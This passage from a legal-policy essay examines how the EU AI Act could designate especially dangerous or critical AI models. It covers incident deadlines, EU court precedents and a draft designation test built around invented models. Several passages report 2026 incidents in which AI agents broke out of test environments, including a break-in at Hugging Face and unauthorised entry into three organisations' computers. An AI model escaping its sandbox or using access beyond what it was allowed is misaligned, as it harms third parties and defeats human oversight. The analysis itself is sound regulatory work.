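With 200 organisations it is 87%. The head start should go first to firms whose patches protect many others, and it has to be short. A rival matched Mythos within weeks, so holding Mythos back for longer would not have kept that capability from attackers.

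### Faster incident reports

The Code sets four deadlines for first reporting a serious incident under Article 55:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

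The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines for infrastructure and deaths match those the Act sets for high-risk AI systems, as reprinted on ai-act-law.eu. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, which makes OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face easier to classify.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a company sees odd traffic on 1 March but doesn't connect it to its model until 20 March, the report is due on 25 March. A stricter rule could require a warning of a few sentences within 24 hours of the first reasonable suspicion, with the analysis to follow. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, already requires a 24-hour warning from many essential organisations after a significant incident. Some early warnings would be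 wrong, so the AI Office would need to treat them as provisional.

Near misses are a bigger gap in reporting. Signatories must consider them in their own risk assessments, but they have no general duty to report a near miss by itself. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has yet to test this claim, but if it is even roughly right, a regulator that hears only about serious harm will miss most of the warning signs.

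If Clerk starts misreading drug doses on Monday morning, the hospital has the most urgent need for a report. A notice to the AI Office on Wednesday won't help a nurse on Monday afternoon. Providers of strategically significant models should therefore also have to warn the companies that build on their models, which would pass the warning on to customers such as the hospital.

### Continuity for dependent users

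Neither Article 55 nor the Code obliges a provider to keep a model available, and the Code can require a provider to withdraw one. Such a continuity duty would be new to the Act's model rules, though not to EU law. Under DORA, a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

Legislators could similarly require a model's provider to announce a withdrawal or major change several months ahead, keep the old version running in the meantime, and help customers move. In the earlier example, Clerk's sudden disappearance caused a loss of 5,400 hospital-days because switching took 30 days. If the provider had to keep Clerk running for 60 days after announcing its withdrawal, every hospital could switch in time and the loss would be close to zero.

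That calculation holds only if the provider can pay its bills. A bankrupt company can't run a model just because the law requires it to, so the duty might also have to require the provider to set aside money for an orderly shutdown, or to have an agreement that lets another firm run the weights. Both are expensive for a small provider. Running an old model alongside its successor also takes up chips that could serve new customers.

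Hospitals could get some of the same protection for less money by rehearsing the switch every year, which would also help in a bankruptcy or a cyberattack. The best arrangement probably combines rehearsals by the hospital with a few months' notice from the provider. Any notice requirement would need an exception for emergencies. If attackers learn to make Clerk leak patient records, the provider must be able to shut it down the same day.

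### US state laws and company promises

American states have adopted lighter versions of some of these duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and report on new models before release. The law requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It requires companies to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

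New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 has the most demanding provision of the three, an annual independent audit. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release four or five models between audits, so an annual audit is better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures than to deciding whether a particular model is safe.

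The Code is stricter than California's law on outside testing, but California's emergency deadline is shorter. The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026 would see more than either the Code or the law requires, as long as the companies keep giving them access. Leading AI companies also pledged in a White House accord to work with external auditors or evaluators, but that accord is voluntary too. An EU duty could make such promises enforceable while asking for little beyond what the companies have already described as desirable.

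### Delayed releases and the advantage of large firms

The main objection to extra duties is that they would delay the release of new models in Europe. The median leading model has recently stayed on top for about seven weeks, so a four-week wait could take up more than half of a company's time in the lead. The company might therefore launch in the United States first. Attackers elsewhere could then use the model against European security teams that did not yet have it, so the delay would protect nobody.

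This is a good argument against making companies wait only in Europe, but a weaker one against testing. Evaluators working alongside the developer can finish much of their work before training ends, and if they find a serious flaw, the company will usually want to fix it in every market. Companies that follow the Code already have to make time for outside tests, so the extra delay would come mainly from waiting for approval. That is the best reason to keep any approval period short and reserve it for models that exceed a danger threshold.

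Paperwork also takes time. During the drafting of the Code, some in industry complained that six-monthly assessments would pull safety engineers off research to write redundant documents. The final text keeps six-monthly reports only for each company's most capable models, and a company can skip a report if the model hasn't changed or a stronger model will be out within a month.

The other worry is that large companies can afford duties that a newcomer could not. If compliance costs €10 million a year, a company with €20 billion in turnover spends 0.05% of its turnover on it, while one with €100 million spends 10%. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The Code lets small and medium-sized firms write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. A designation that covers only a few exceptional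 models would also exempt most newcomers.

The rule on similarly safe models gives established companies an advantage. Anthropic can assess Opus once and then release several smaller models with little extra work. A start-up whose first model is no more capable than Haiku usually has no assessed model of its own for comparison, so it may have to do the full assessment. The AI Office could reduce this disadvantage by confidentially comparing the start-up's model with those that larger companies have already submitted, and exempting the model from outside evaluation if it clearly adds no new risk.

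## What makes a designation hold up in court?

A provider has two months and ten days after receiving a designation decision to ask the General Court to annul it. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The judges can annul or uphold a designation, but they can't replace it with their own decision, as they can with a fine.

Going to court does not suspend the extra duties. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, asked the General Court to suspend its designation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and the court refused in February 2024. The full judgment came quickly, eight months after ByteDance brought its case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024). By comparison, the fashion retailer Zalando got its judgment more than two years after its designation.

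EU judges assess a decision on the facts at the time the Commission took it. Rivals now tend to overtake the leading AI model within weeks, so even a fast judgment would probably come after the designated model had lost its lead. Losing the lead may be a reason to end the designation, but it doesn't make the original decision unlawful.

### What the judges check

| Check | Question | A designation that would fail |
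|---|---|---|
| Competence | Does the law give the Commission this power? | It requires the provider to get a licence |
| Clear criterion | Could the provider have known what would count? | The Commission chose the danger level after seeing the results |
| Correct facts | Are the figures right? | The testers used a different model |
| No manifest error | Does the evidence plausibly support the conclusion? | A multiple-choice quiz "proves" that a model can attack a power station |
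| Reasons (Article 296 TFEU) | Can the provider and the court follow the reasoning? | The decision says only that experts agree |
| Right to be heard (Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights) | Could the provider answer the evidence against it? | The Commission relies on a comparison it never disclosed |
| Equal treatment | Did like cases get like treatment? | Two models have the same results, but only one has extra duties |
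| Proportionality | Do the duties go further than necessary? | The provider must guard a model that anyone can download |

The judges decide for themselves what the law means and whether the facts are correct. They are more lenient on technical assessments, such as whether a test result shows a dangerous ability, where they mostly look for manifest errors. Even then, the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), a merger case, that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. A court wouldn't repeat a cyber test on Locksmith, the hypothetical hacking model, but if the Commission had left out three failed runs, it might well ask why.

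A 1991 Court of Justice ruling (C-269/90) concerned a dispute similar to one about unique capability. The Technical University of Munich had imported a Japanese electron microscope, and the Commission refused to let it in duty-free because it thought a European microscope was just as good. The Court declared that decision invalid. The Commission had relied on a group of experts without making sure that they knew the relevant sciences, including chemistry and biology. It had also given the university no chance to put its case to the group, and had given too few reasons for its decision. The Court held that these procedural guarantees matter even more when an authority has room for technical judgement. If the AI Office concluded that a biology model had no equal, it would need biologists to assess the model and would have to let the provider answer them.

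### TikTok and the gatekeeper presumption

The DMA's gatekeeper rules resemble the AI Act's compute threshold, because they also start from a presumption. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- it has a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the Union or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same service in at least three member states;
- the service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union;
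- it has had that many users in each of the last three years.

The company can then argue that, exceptionally, it isn't a gatekeeper.

ByteDance did not dispute that it met the conditions. TikTok had 125 million end users in the Union in 2022, nearly three times the threshold, according to the *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). ByteDance argued that the numbers were misleading because its turnover in the Union was below €7.5 billion and its market value came mainly from China. It also considered itself a challenger to the gatekeepers, since many TikTok users also used other platforms and Facebook and Instagram were bigger. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening a market investigation, and the General Court dismissed ByteDance's action.

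ByteDance argued that evidence raising doubts about the presumption should be enough to make the Commission investigate, but the General Court required evidence showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was open to question. TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, and the judges saw no reason why a former challenger could not become a gatekeeper.

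The Commission won despite making two mistakes. It had dismissed ByteDance's low turnover in the Union as irrelevant, which the judges called an error of law, but the error was harmless because the rest of the reasoning supported the same conclusion. It had also found that ByteDance had its own "ecosystem" of connected services without first letting the company comment, which infringed its right to be heard. To have the decision annulled on that ground, ByteDance only had to show that a hearing might have changed the outcome. It could not, because the Commission had assumed in its other arguments that there was no ecosystem.

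The AI Office could protect its own decisions in the same way. Suppose a decision to designate Locksmith mentions a disputed report that criminals have already used the model. If the Commission adds that the model would qualify even if the report were false, an error about the criminals probably won't invalidate the decision.

ByteDance also showed the court a chart that it had not given the Commission, and the judges refused to consider it. A model provider should therefore submit its best evidence before the Commission decides, even if it expects to sue. This is fair only if the provider has enough time. ByteDance had one week to answer the Commission's preliminary views, after at least four meetings with the Commission, but a week would hardly be enough for a model provider to check thousands of test runs.

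ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P), and the Court of Justice held a hearing in May 2026. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer claimed 70% to 80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok. On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court to dismiss the appeal. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

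However, Schrepel (2026) points out in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the Court had asked Biondi about only part of the appeal. Wolters Kluwer lists ByteDance's rights of defence as one of the two main issues at the hearing, so the opinion may not settle that issue. The Court had apparently not ruled by early December.

In July 2026 the General Court also upheld Apple's designation for the App Store and iOS. The judges treated the versions of the App Store for different Apple devices as a single service because they share the same purpose, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). If a provider split one AI model into several versions to avoid a threshold, a court might similarly treat them as a single model, although the AI Act designates models and not services. In June, however, the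 General Court had partly sided with Meta in a DMA case, which Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) describes as a setback for the Commission.

### Zalando, Stripchat and Amazon

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission designates online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union as "very large". A company can't avoid designation by arguing that it has little impact, so it has to challenge either the user count or the law itself.

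Zalando challenged how the Commission counted its users (T-348/23). It sells clothes itself but also lets other sellers use its site through a "Partner Programme". It argued that only the programme was an online platform under the DSA, according to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*. The General Court agreed on that point but still upheld the designation in September 2025. The Commission had counted all 83 million users of the site. Zalando could have stayed below the threshold by showing that more than 38 million of them never saw another seller's products, but it couldn't tell which users had seen them. The court therefore let the Commission count everyone, as Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports.

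This would help a regulator whose evidence depends on a provider's poor records. Clerk, the ordinary model in the software of 1,200 hospitals, might handle drug doses in some of them and only newsletters in others. If its provider couldn't say which, a court might allow the Commission to assume that all of them use it for drug doses, which would give the provider a good reason to find out.

The adult site Stripchat had a different dispute about numbers. It reported about 31 million users after removing the 49% of visitors who, by its estimate, had left after viewing one page:

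62 million × (1 − 0.49) ≈ 31.6 million

The Commission replied that the figure of 62 million already left out most of these people, so Stripchat was subtracting them twice. In October 2026 the General Court accepted that the Commission could refuse the deduction (T-134/24). Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission may reject a company's figures without prescribing a counting method, as long as it gives sufficient reasons. The Commission also doesn't have to clean up the company's data.

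Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method leads to an "incoherent, uneven application of the law". The complaint is fair, although it didn't win Zalando the case. The Commission's loss in the supervisory fee cases shows that it can't always rely on improvised methods.

In Case T-367/23, Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users (Pingen, 2025, *GC*) but argued that the DSA's threshold was itself unlawful because the resulting duties infringed its fundamental rights. Parliament and the Council joined the Commission in defending the designation (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). The General Court dismissed the action in November 2025. It found that the DSA could interfere with Amazon's rights but that the interference was justified, according to BEUC (2025), a consumer organisation that intervened on the Commission's side. The judges reasoned that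 very large platforms can pose systemic risks by spreading illegal content or undermining consumer protection (The Brussels Times, *Amazon may remain subject to additional EU regulations, EU Court rules*, 2025).

Both Zalando and Amazon said they would appeal. There was no known Court of Justice ruling in either case by early December 2026.

A threshold set in the law itself is probably easier to defend than one the Commission chooses, because EU judges give Parliament and the Council a lot of freedom in political decisions. A company challenging the threshold has to show that the legislators made a serious mistake. The cases about user counts are a weaker guide to tests of what a model can do. The parties in those cases could argue about how to count users, but they agreed on why users were being counted. With a test such as "able to attack a protected network", they would first argue about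 what the test should be.

### MetLife and the missing estimate

ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon had all passed a numerical threshold. The Commission would have no threshold to rely on if it designated a model with little training compute and few business users under Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria without weighting them. An American case better illustrates what could go wrong.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can designate large financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision. One ground for designation is that a company's financial distress could threaten the stability of the United States. The law lists ten factors to consider but sets no thresholds for them. In December 2014 the Council voted nine to one to designate the insurer MetLife. The Council's staff had met with the company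 twelve times, and MetLife had submitted more than 21,000 pages.

In 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, rescinded MetLife's designation. She found in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016) that the Council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. The Council had said in that guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but for MetLife it skipped that step and looked only at what would happen if distress occurred.

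The guidance also required damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy, but the Council never estimated the losses. It observed that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of security backed by MetLife and "could sustain losses", without saying how much they would lose or which of them would then get into financial trouble. It also refused to deduct $48.7 billion for collateral, meaning assets that creditors could keep if MetLife didn't pay. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". She also faulted the Council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

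Her point about prediction applies well to EU law. A list of 1,200 hospitals that use Clerk shows how many could be affected, but not how badly. The Commission would need to estimate how much work each hospital would lose and for how long. The provider could challenge the estimate, but the court would have some reasoning to review.

The Court of Justice has held that the Commission can't depart from its published guidelines without giving good reasons (*Dansk Rørindustri*, C-189/02 P, 2005). But in September 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's ban on Booking's takeover of the travel agency eTraveli, even though the Commission's merger guidelines did not describe the kind of harm it feared. Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* reports that the judges considered the guidelines a general framework, not a closed list. The judges also found material errors in the Commission's market-share calculation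 but accepted its other evidence as cogent, consistent and complete.

Collyer's argument about cost in *MetLife*, which relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling about American agencies, carries over least to EU law. ByteDance similarly told the Commission that designation would bring heavy compliance costs, but the General Court let the Commission disregard this because it did not directly relate to the DMA's thresholds. Under the AI Act, the Article 55 duties follow automatically from a designation, so the legislators have already done most of the weighing of burdens against benefits. If a future law let the Commission choose extra duties for each model, the Commission would have to justify the burden of each duty, and *MetLife* would become more relevant.

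It is also only one first-instance judgment. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right. American courts also review such designations under their own "arbitrary and capricious" standard.

### What a defensible test needs

These cases suggest that a regulator should set the trigger for designation before it looks at any particular model. When the Commission designated ByteDance and Amazon, the numbers were already in the law, so the companies had little chance of disputing them. The Commission managed without a fixed counting method in the Stripchat case, but only after a long argument about visitors who had left after one page.

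The trigger should create a presumption, so that the Commission doesn't have to prove everything as the American regulators did. The provider must be able to rebut it, or the test would also catch harmless models and could be challenged as disproportionate. The DMA's standard of proof for rebuttals is probably too strict here. A service with 125 million users is clearly above a threshold of 45 million, but a model's test results contain measurement error. A provider that raises serious doubt about a result should get a second test.

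A designation is also stronger when several independent lines of evidence could each support it alone. Suppose the law requires a model to pass a cyber test, have no equal and have 1,000 users. If the Commission is wrong about any one of these conditions, the designation fails. But if the Commission has three kinds of evidence that the model can attack a network, the court can reject one and still uphold the designation. A good legal test therefore has few conditions, with plenty of evidence for each.

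The extra duties should match the reason for designation. In Zalando's case, the judges cited the risk that large platforms could help distribute dangerous or illegal goods, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando's status as very large online platform under DSA*. A similar defence would fail for a duty unrelated to the risk behind the designation.

None of these judgments requires an expiry date. But the DMA requires the Commission to review gatekeepers at least every three years, and the DSA ends a platform's designation once it has been below the threshold for a full year. AI models lose their lead much faster than that. A designation without an end date would become harder to justify as the model loses its lead, so an expiry date and a way to leave early would make it more proportionate.

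### A draft designation test

No institution has proposed the following test, and its thresholds are invented for illustration. Adopting it would require an amendment to the AI Act, because it creates another tier and because dependence alone does not fit the Act's definition of systemic risk.

1. The law presumes that a model qualifies on capability if it completes at least three out of ten attacks, without human help, on each of two test networks built by different teams. The Commission must publish the rules of both tests before using them.
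2. The law presumes that a model qualifies on dependence if its sudden loss would cost the Union at least 3,000 hospital-days, or an equivalent amount of another essential service.
3. The provider receives the evidence, without other companies' secrets, and has 20 working days to respond. If it raises serious doubt about a result, the Commission must order a new test.
4. The decision must contain at least two independent kinds of evidence, explain whether each would be enough alone, and answer the provider's main arguments.
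5. Designation on capability allows extra duties on testing, security, access and incident reports. Designation on dependence allows extra duties on continuity, advance notice and incident reports.
6. The designation ends after 12 months unless the Commission renews it on fresh evidence. It ends sooner if anyone can download an equally capable model or, for dependence, if the expected loss falls below the threshold.

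A model doesn't have to be unique to meet the test, because a designation based on uniqueness would be open to challenge as soon as a rival caught up. A downloadable equivalent still matters, because restricting one model achieves little when attackers can run an equally capable one themselves.

### Three models before the court

Postcard is a third invented model, after Locksmith and Clerk in the earlier examples. It writes marketing emails and answers customers' questions. It took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has 40,000 business users, more than the other two combined.

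| | Locksmith | Postcard | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks completed on the first network | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Attacks completed on the second network | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Registered business users | 400 | 40,000 | 60 |
| Hospital-days lost if it disappears | 0 | 0 | 2,520 or 4,680 |
| Result | In, on capability | Out | Disputed |

#### Locksmith

Locksmith's results are unlikely to be due to luck. A model with a true success rate of 30% would complete eight or more attacks in only about one in 600 ten-attack tests.

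The provider's best argument is that the test networks had no human defenders. Real companies employ people who notice intruders, so the tests might show that Locksmith is skilful but not that it is dangerous. The provider could cite Dyson's successful complaint that vacuum cleaners were tested with an empty dust container.

The regulator could reply that the law defines the danger level as completing these attacks, and that many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night. It could also point to a second kind of evidence, such as security firms' records showing that Locksmith found serious flaws in systems that did have defenders. The provider could have asked for a test with defenders during its 20 days. The regulator should win this case fairly comfortably.

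#### Postcard

Postcard's training compute puts it in the existing systemic-risk class unless its provider successfully contests that. It wouldn't enter the further tier, because it can't carry out attacks and its customers could write their own emails until they found a replacement.

Its provider has little to complain about and could at most object to the Commission's reasons, for example if the published decision said that Postcard's next version might be dangerous and this worried customers. The Commission could reply that a decision not to designate leaves the provider's legal position unchanged, so there is nothing to annul. Apple faced a similar problem when it went to court over its messaging service iMessage, which the Commission had investigated but not designated. The General Court found Apple's legal actions inadmissible, as Xinhua reports.

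Locksmith's provider is more likely to ask why Postcard, which has a hundred times as many business users, has no extra duties. But equal treatment applies to comparable situations, and the number of people who send emails with Postcard doesn't show whether it can break into a network.

#### Clerk

Hospitals would lose 15% of their work until a replacement for Clerk was running. The result depends on how long that would take:

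3,000 ÷ (1,200 × 0.15) ≈ 16.7 days

Clerk's provider ran a trial in three hospitals, which needed 14 days on average. That gives a loss of 2,520 hospital-days, which is too low for Clerk to be designated. The Commission ran a trial in eight other hospitals, which needed 26 days on average. That gives a loss of 4,680 hospital-days, which is high enough for designation.

The provider's best challenge is that the Commission picked hospitals with old software, and that a careful regulator would not base a designation on eight of them. It can also argue that Clerk has five adequate rivals, but this is weaker because a hospital would still need weeks to switch to one. Biondi gave a similar argument little weight in TikTok's case, since people's use of other networks doesn't by itself show that TikTok is unimportant.

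On the first point, the regulator could pool the two trials. All eleven hospitals together took 22.7 days on average:

1,200 × 0.15 × 22.7 ≈ 4,090 hospital-days

Clerk would therefore qualify even if the provider's trial counted in full. The Commission would also need a second kind of evidence, perhaps records of how long hospitals had taken to change similar software. If those records agreed with the trials, judges reviewing the designation for manifest error would probably uphold it. If the decision didn't mention the provider's trial at all, the Commission would probably lose, whatever the right number was.

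Clerk's provider could then escape the designation by helping the hospitals rehearse. If the average fell to 16 days, the expected loss would be 2,880 hospital-days and the designation would end. The hospitals would also be safer, which was the reason for designating Clerk.

### A test that catches only American companies

If every model above the danger level came from the United States, the providers could argue that the test was a trade barrier disguised as a safety rule. The suspicion has some basis, because legislators can choose a threshold knowing which companies are above it.

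An American provider challenging its designation in the EU courts would probably rely on the general principle of equal treatment, which foreign companies can invoke. The General Court considered ByteDance's complaint that the Commission had accepted other companies' "qualitative" arguments, but rejected it because those decisions concerned different kinds of service. An American provider would have a much better case if a European model had scored as high and had not been designated. Without such a model, the provider would have to show that the criterion itself was unfair.

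Two Hungarian tax cases suggest that a neutral test may lawfully affect mainly foreign companies, but that a special rule that skews the result against them is much harder to defend. In *Vodafone Magyarország* (C-75/18, 2020), foreign-owned companies paid most of a tax on telecoms turnover because they were the largest. The Court of Justice held that this was not discrimination in itself, since turnover is a neutral measure. In *Hervis Sport* (C-385/12, 2014), Hungary had added together the turnover of linked companies before applying its retail tax. The Court found that this could be discriminatory if it mostly pushed foreign-owned chains into the highest band. Both cases concerned companies from other member states, which EU law protects more strongly than American ones.

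The compute threshold is probably vulnerable to legal challenge, since France wants to raise it and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude both Mistral models on Epoch AI's list. If the Commission's files showed that officials had chosen the number to exclude those models, a provider still above it could claim that they had misused their power. A danger level set by security experts, with their reasons on record, would be easier to defend.

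It also helps a designation if the rules cover a European company. After Zalando lost its court case, a Commission spokesperson said that the DSA applies "to all online platforms in the EU, including European ones like Zalando", according to European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle*. The DMA has no equally good example, because its gatekeepers are all American or Chinese except Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. The General Court has still upheld the designations of ByteDance and Apple.

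If no European model reached the danger level at first, the Commission could still test the best ones and publish the results. If a French model completed one attack in ten and Locksmith completed eight in ten, those results would explain the difference in treatment better than a promise of neutrality.

The US government could also complain to the World Trade Organization, whose rules on services can cover measures that disadvantage foreign suppliers in practice. Companies generally can't rely on those rules in the EU courts. The EU could invoke the exceptions for public order and safety, but it would have to show that the duties were necessary. The US might also impose tariffs without filing a complaint, in which case an EU court ruling upholding the designation would be of limited use.

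## Which models could such a power reach?

Locksmith, Postcard and Clerk were all on sale in Europe when the Commission tested them. A real frontier model may spend months inside the company that built it, and some are never released. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). The leading model now typically stays ahead for about seven weeks, so a model kept in-house for six months may have lost its lead by the time it is released. A designation that can only reach models on the market may therefore miss the period when a model is most unusual.

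### Placing a model on the market

The Act's duties for models apply to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the Union market. That means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's guidelines give examples such as offering the model through a programming interface, building it into a chatbot or copying it onto a customer's servers. The definitions set no minimum number of customers, so a trial with a single bank in Frankfurt would probably count, as would a limited release to vetted partners if any of them received the model in the Union.

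Internal use is much less clear, and Recital 97's statements about it are hard to reconcile. If a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union, so a coding assistant for a laboratory's engineers in Dublin might be enough. But the recital exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

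Suppose a company uses its best model only to write code for a chatbot that it sells. The Commission could call this work essential to a product. The company would reply that it could have built the chatbot without the model, only more slowly. The word "always" in the recital might mean that the internal exemption never covers systemic-risk models, which would decide the case in the Commission's favour. But a recital cannot extend the Act by itself, and the "relevant" obligations may just be those that apply once a model is on the market. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

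### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that the company also means to sell hardly has science as its sole purpose. The exclusion better fits a model that a laboratory builds to automate its own AI research and never sells. Automating AI research is also one of the uses that worry researchers most, because such a model could help build stronger successors faster than people can check them. The Code of Practice lists this ability among the sources of systemic risk, but it can't bring a model under the Act if Article 2(6) excludes that model.

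Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory test probably doesn't fit that definition.

Other provisions support the opposite reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. Two recitals extend the duties on risk and cybersecurity to the model's entire life cycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run.

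One way to reconcile these rules is to apply the duties to a model's earlier development, but only once the model is on the market. While the model is in the laboratory, the company owes nothing under Article 55. Once the company places it on the market, it must show that it dealt with the risks of development, and a failure during testing can become a breach. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, seems to read the Act this way. He says that developers must "have addressed" safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* This reading gives both articles some effect, but it leaves a gap. If a model escapes and its developer scraps it without ever releasing it, the developer never becomes its provider and has breached nothing, however much damage the model did.

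The Commission could also rely on its guidelines, which treat everything that one company builds on the same large pre-training run as a single model. On that reading, if a company already sells one version and is testing a stronger one from the same run, the model is already on the market and Article 2(8) no longer excludes the tests. This argument doesn't work for a model from a new run, and a court could reject the Commission's broad definition of a model.

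### The 2026 test incidents

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was one of several such incidents in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' computers without permission during tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, which gave the models internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

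The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on losses of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen told the panel incidents had also occurred at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. But the Commission is known to have followed up only with OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, so it sent formal requests. The panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and the Commission sent a further set on 6 November.

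According to KultureGeek, the companies replied on 24 November. As of early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced a fine or the formal investigations predicted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

Commission officials have given slightly different accounts of the law. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman, said the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Another official, quoted by Punto Informatico, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Lawyers dispute this, and four MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, say the current rules do not cover research, testing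 or development.

The MEPs' reading seems closer to the text. Article 2(8) depends on whether anyone has placed the model on the market, and a break-in is not a supply in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission would have a stronger case if it argued that the companies had failed to assess the risks of developing models they were already selling or later sold. It would need to know exactly which models were involved, and ECO reports that the Commission wants to find out.

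Even then, a fine could be difficult to impose. The Article 55 duties applied in July 2026, but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that ended before that date. This defence would not cover poor safeguards that continued into August, or later incidents.

### Models withheld from the Union

A company can avoid the Act more simply by not offering its model in the Union, although its customers may still bring the model in. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into a product that it sells in Spain. Under the guidelines, the model is then on the Union market and the American developer is its provider.

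The developer can prevent this by excluding the Union from its terms "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the Canadian firm sells in Spain anyway, it becomes the provider. For a systemic-risk model, it would have all the Article 55 duties, even if it had access only through an interface and had no weights to protect. It would probably leave the Spanish market rather than take on those duties.

Withholding a model, like delaying its release, does little to protect Europeans from attackers elsewhere. A foreign government can also block access. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to test Mythos after US export control orders.

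Heavier duties would give providers more reason to stay out of the EU market. Locksmith's provider would lose only 400 customers by doing so, whereas a company that sells a chatbot to the general public would lose a very large market. Legislators could respond by extending the Act to models that foreseeably cause serious harm in the Union. The Court of Justice accepted a similar approach in a competition case, *Intel v Commission* (C-413/14 P, 2017), allowing the Commission to act against conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union. Even with such an extension, the Commission couldn't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas.

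### Open-weight models

A developer that uploads its model's weights for download in the Union places the model on the market. It remains the provider even if another company hosts the file. An open licence does not exempt the developer from the duties for systemic-risk models.

Once a model's weights have been openly released, nobody can take them back. The Commission can request a recall under Article 93, and the developer can delete the file from its own page. But if 50,000 people have already downloaded the model and 99% of them delete their copies, 500 copies remain, and any of their owners can upload the model again. According to Recital 112, early notification is especially important because compliance may be harder after an open release.

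A designation after release can require the developer to test the model, warn people about what it finds and take more care with the next version, but it can't restore safeguards that users have removed. To be of much use, the designation has to come before the developer releases the weights, but that is when the developer can best argue that Article 2(8) puts the model outside the Act.

### Modified versions

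Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit for modifying it is:

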